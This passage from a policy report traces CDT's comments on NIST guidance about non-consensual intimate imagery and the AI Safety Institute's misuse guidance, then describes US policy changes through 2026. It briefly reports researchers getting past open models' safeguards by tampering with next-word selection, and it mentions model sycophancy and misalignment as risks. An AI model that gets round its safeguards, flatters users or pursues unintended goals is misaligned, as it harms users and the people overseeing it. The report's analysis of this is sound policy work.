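| Address unequal performance | Adds the finding on non-native English writers, but no comparable finding on skin tone | Partly met |

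NIST moved closer to CDT's view of the facts about consent than to its view of how to respond to them. In April, NIST had already acknowledged that an image may not reveal whether there was consent. In November, it added that keyword filters are likely to be less helpful against NCII because much adult nudity is consensual or depicts nobody real. It still suggested cleaning datasets with classifiers trained on CSAM, NCII and other explicit images, but warned that filters could remove too much.

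CDT had also argued that labelling an abusive image as synthetic would not undo the harm of distributing it. NIST had said much the same in April. In November it added that abusers could mark real CSAM as AI-generated, making investigators less likely to look for the child. CDT had not raised this danger. NIST also proposed research into relieving victims of the burden of proof when they seek to have AI-generated NCII removed. It said public feedback had informed the report but did not link these changes to particular commenters.

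Congress later addressed the removal of NCII in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act made it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images of identifiable people, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. A platform must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a statement that the depicted person did not consent, so the platform does not have to infer this from the image. But 48 hours leaves little time to check the statement, and a cautious platform may remove lawful images too.

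California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free detection tool. State lawmakers later postponed the act's start to August 2026. The act only requires each tool to recognise its own provider's content, so a person with an image of unknown origin may have to try several.

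## The AI Safety Institute and the dispute over what counts as safety

In November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that would test advanced models and write safety guidance for their developers. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi, the listed author of the AI RMF, as chief technology officer. Raimondo also announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had more than 200 members from industry, universities and civil society. NIST (2024) said the consortium would help develop guidelines for red-teaming, testing models' capabilities, managing risk and watermarking synthetic content.

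Members worked in numbered groups and task forces. For example, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on the institute's misuse guidance, lists Jonas Schuett of GovAI as a member of Task Force 5.1. CDT called itself an "active" member in letters of September 2024 and March 2025 but didn't name a group or task force, so outsiders can't judge what it achieved inside the consortium. CDT's public comments on the same guidance are much more informative.

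### The July 2024 draft on misuse

The guidance, NIST AI 800-1, first appeared as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It dealt with people deliberately causing harm with large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. The institute's examples were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; deception; and the generation of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

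Before training a model, a developer following the draft would write a list of "threat profiles", each naming a dangerous capability, the people who might exploit it and what they would do with it. It would estimate the damage in each case, compared with what the same people could do using existing tools, and set a limit on acceptable risk. Once the model existed, the developer would measure its dangerous capabilities and have a red team try to get past the safeguards. It would release the model only if the remaining risk was within the limit, then monitor for misuse and publish regular reports.

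The institute excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact). It called these risks important and told developers to manage them under other guidance, including the AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile.

### CDT's objection

In a joint response in September 2024, CDT and Data & Society, a nonprofit that researches the social effects of data and AI, called the exclusion "a significant oversight" and asked the AI Safety Institute to cover all three risks.

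They first pointed out that people can misuse a model to discriminate. They cited researchers who bypassed the safeguards of open models by interfering with how the models choose their next word. One of the requests in that study was for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. This is deliberate misuse by the institute's own definition. The institute had included NCII, which usually harms one person at a time, so it could not easily answer that it was concerned only with threats to public safety. It is hard to see why the document should cover NCII but not a campaign of racist threats written with a model.

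The study showed that safeguards were weak, but not that bigots gain much from a language model. A landlord who wants to turn away Black tenants can do so without one. CDT and Data & Society also thought that bias, discrimination and false information were likely to be at least as common as other kinds of misuse, but they gave no figures, and much of the bias they had in mind is accidental. Hallucination fits the argument worst, because it is an error rather than something the user was trying to produce.

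CDT and Data & Society also argued that the harms already on the institute's list fall unequally. NCII disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and different kinds of phishing catch people of different ages. The evidence on NCII is good, but the most striking figure in the letter, that 96% of deepfake videos online are non-consensual intimate depictions, comes from a 2019 count and doesn't show who appears in them. The age difference in phishing is real too, but calling it discrimination is a stretch, and CDT and Data & Society claim only that it "arguably" reflects unequal access to information.

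The draft required a threat profile to describe the attacker, the capability and the task, and an impact assessment to cover scale and probability, but the institute did not ask in either step who the victims would be. A developer could therefore assess the risk of NCII without noticing that most of the victims are women, and might then design its reporting system without consulting any women.

Safeguards can also do harm. CDT and Data & Society cited a study in which automated filtering of training data disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ+ people, and warned that tools for detecting NCII might fail similarly. The filter in that study selected images by how well they matched their captions, so the study doesn't show that abuse detectors have the same fault. But the worry is reasonable, and it concerns something the institute was asking developers to do. A team that builds an abuse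 filter on the institute's advice may never consult the AI RMF to check whether the filter treats groups equally.

CDT and Data & Society concluded that the exclusion would make the management of misuse less effective and suggest to developers that discrimination mattered less. The first claim follows from their points about victims and safeguards, but the second is a prediction about how companies read guidance, and they offered no evidence for it in the letter. The prediction also doesn't account for the sentence in which the institute told developers to manage the excluded risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks that concentrated on severe dangers such as weapons and cyber attacks, so the draft can't have caused that focus, though it may have reinforced it.

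The argument supports adding deliberate discrimination to the document as a kind of misuse, asking who is likely to be harmed, and testing whether safeguards work equally well for different groups. Those changes might have taken a page. The argument gives little reason to cover accidental bias, such as a hiring model that scores qualified women too low. A cross-reference to the AI RMF is enough for that, as long as the AI RMF continues to cover it.

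### The case for a narrow document

Narrow guidance can be specific. For example, the institute's next draft added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, with advice that would make no sense for a credit-scoring model. Broad guidance also makes it harder for companies to work out what applies to them. Schuett and colleagues complained that the July draft was already unclear about which models it covered. They estimated that at least 180 released models met its criteria for size and training method, and thought that few if any of them posed serious risks.

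Other groups besides CDT saw gaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, noted a need for guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse and left the other risks to future documents. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also accepted this focus and asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted more on accidental harm in the document itself, in the appendix on biology.

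If the institute had accepted every such request, it would have ended up rewriting the AI RMF. But the groups worried about misalignment had a stronger case for a new document than CDT did, because NIST had already published a good deal on bias but little on loss of control.

### Outside experts, tests and risk tolerance

In the rest of the September letter, CDT and Data & Society called for a sociotechnical approach, which means assessing a model together with the people and institutions around it. The institute had acknowledged that misuse depends partly on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, but CDT and Data & Society thought it had not applied this in its recommendations. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and likely victims from the planning stage onward. Epidemiologists, for example, could help a developer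 judge biological risks and weigh them against the value of open scientific information.

They also asked that red teams include people who study how criminals manipulate their victims, because specialists in sophisticated cyber attacks might overlook ordinary phishing. They wanted testers to know the common ways of getting around safeguards and to test the model as customers will use it, including any filters and tools.

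Developers often can't test a dangerous ability directly, so they test something safer that resembles it. CDT and Data & Society asked the institute to make developers explain how much the result might differ from the real risk. They suggested that sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, is a reasonable sign of manipulative ability in a general model but means little in an app that sets reminders. Where a result is ambiguous, they wanted developers to consult outside experts and affected communities, because their own employees have an incentive to choose the reassuring interpretation.

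CDT and Data & Society were in one respect more permissive than the institute on risk tolerance. The draft called for developers to set risk limits early, before they knew what the model could do or which safeguards would work. CDT and Data & Society feared readers would conclude that a developer must never release a model with a risk it could not reduce, even if the benefits were much larger. They wanted developers to revise their limits as they learned more, and to publish how they had weighed risks, costs and benefits.

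Other commenters wanted less flexibility. MIRI asked for concrete "red lines" and quantitative limits reviewed by a third party. The Center for AI Policy later asked that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Flexible limits have the incentive problem that the ACLU had raised about the AI RMF, since a company could decide after testing that its limit was too strict. CDT and Data & Society saw this danger and relied on disclosure to reduce it. Disclosure might work if outsiders can check the estimated benefits, which are usually vaguer than the risks.

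### The second draft and CDT's reply

The institute released its second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. The main changes were new appendices, advice for other companies in the supply chain, more attention to open models, and more emphasis on "marginal risk".

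Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Measuring risk this way keeps developers from blaming a model for dangers that existed before it, but it can also excuse too much. If ten image generators are equally good at producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), each developer can truthfully say its model adds little risk, since abusers could use the other nine.

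The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also dropped the earlier exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination. The institute wrote instead that the document does not address "all important risks", and added a footnote excluding accidental harms to public safety. It again referred readers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. Deliberate discrimination is therefore no longer expressly out of scope, but the document doesn't list it as an example of misuse.

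The gaps that CDT and Data & Society had pointed out mostly remained. A threat profile now had to include the harm, but it still did not have to identify who would suffer it. The institute warned that safeguards can involve trade-offs in cost, transparency, researchers' access and users' privacy, but did not mention that they may work worse for some groups. It did move closer to the September letter's position on red teams by recommending a diversity of perspectives and tests of the model inside a finished product. It also dropped the step in which developers set a limit for each threat profile, and asked them to match safeguards to expected capabilities and record their criteria.

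CDT replied alone in March 2025, in a warmer tone. It called the draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed the advice for other companies in the supply chain and the guidance on weighing benefits against risks. It also said the institute had taken up several themes from its earlier comments. The AI Alliance, another commenter, said NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's own recommendations, so CDT should not get sole credit for the changes.

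CDT now found it understandable that the document did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, since no single document could cover every risk. It asked only that the exclusion not deter developers from working on those risks with the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. In September it had wanted the document widened, but by March it accepted a cross-reference, and it did not explain the change. CDT thanked the institute for making the limited scope more explicit, although the new wording on discrimination was less explicit than the old.

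CDT had three further requests. It wanted developers to use independent experts throughout, including social scientists. In its first draft, the institute had told developers to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, but in the second it listed independence only as one factor to consider. CDT also wanted the institute to explain the purpose of each document it recommended, and wanted developers to consult the documents' intended readers. Finally, it asked for clearer limits on monitoring. In both drafts, the institute told developers to protect users' privacy while looking for misuse, and CDT wanted developers to use methods that show them only anonymous, aggregated information about people's conversations.

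### New priorities in Washington, 2025–26

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. It no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on the problem of models discriminating by race, sex, age or wealth, whereas the new one used "bias" mainly to mean political bias.

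In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. These risks had also been central to AI 800-1, so the new priorities were much closer to the institute's work on misuse than to CDT's objection.

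The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of AI systems. CDT objected that the government should not press for AI models to follow its own interpretation of reality.

This instruction affects the argument over AI 800-1 because a cross-reference to the AI RMF is useful only if the relevant material is still there. Read literally, the instruction covers the AI RMF's items on workforce diversity but not its separate item on testing for fairness and bias. Read more broadly, it could remove much of the material that both drafts, and CDT in March 2025, had relied on to deal with discrimination.

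NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1, though the best evidence for this is slight. Werner's (2024) article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, updated in March 2026, mentions no version later than the second draft.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems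 perform.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October, saying that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies, while others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money. CDT works largely by commenting on published drafts, so the loss of public reports is a practical problem for it whichever side is right.

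The center still asks for comments on its guidance. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.
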